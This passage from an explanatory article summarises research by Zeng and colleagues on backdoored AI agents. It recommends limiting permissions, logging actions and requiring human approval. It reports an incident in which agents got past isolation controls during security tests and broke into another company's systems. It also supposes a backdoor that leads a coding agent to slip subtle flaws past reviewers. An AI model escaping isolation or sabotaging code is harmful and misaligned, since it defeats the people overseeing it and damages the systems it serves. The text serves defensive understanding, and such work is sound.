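The number of edited neurons is a poor guide to the possible damage, because even a short command can download a program of any length and run it with all the agent's permissions. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the damage is limited by those permissions rather than by the size of the edit. An agent without access to passwords can't send them to anyone, whatever its weights contain.

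They recommend keeping credentials, sensitive files and live business systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them. They also recommend logging its commands, file changes and network connections, and requiring a person's approval before it does anything with serious consequences. These measures don't require access to the weights, so they also work for models that people use through a company's servers.

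Restrictions make an agent less useful, and they work only if the software enforces them. Zeng and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got past isolation controls during internal security tests, with some safeguards disabled, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Restrictions also can't prevent harm an agent does within its permitted work. A coding agent has to be able to change code, so a backdoor could make it introduce a subtle flaw that a reviewer might approve.
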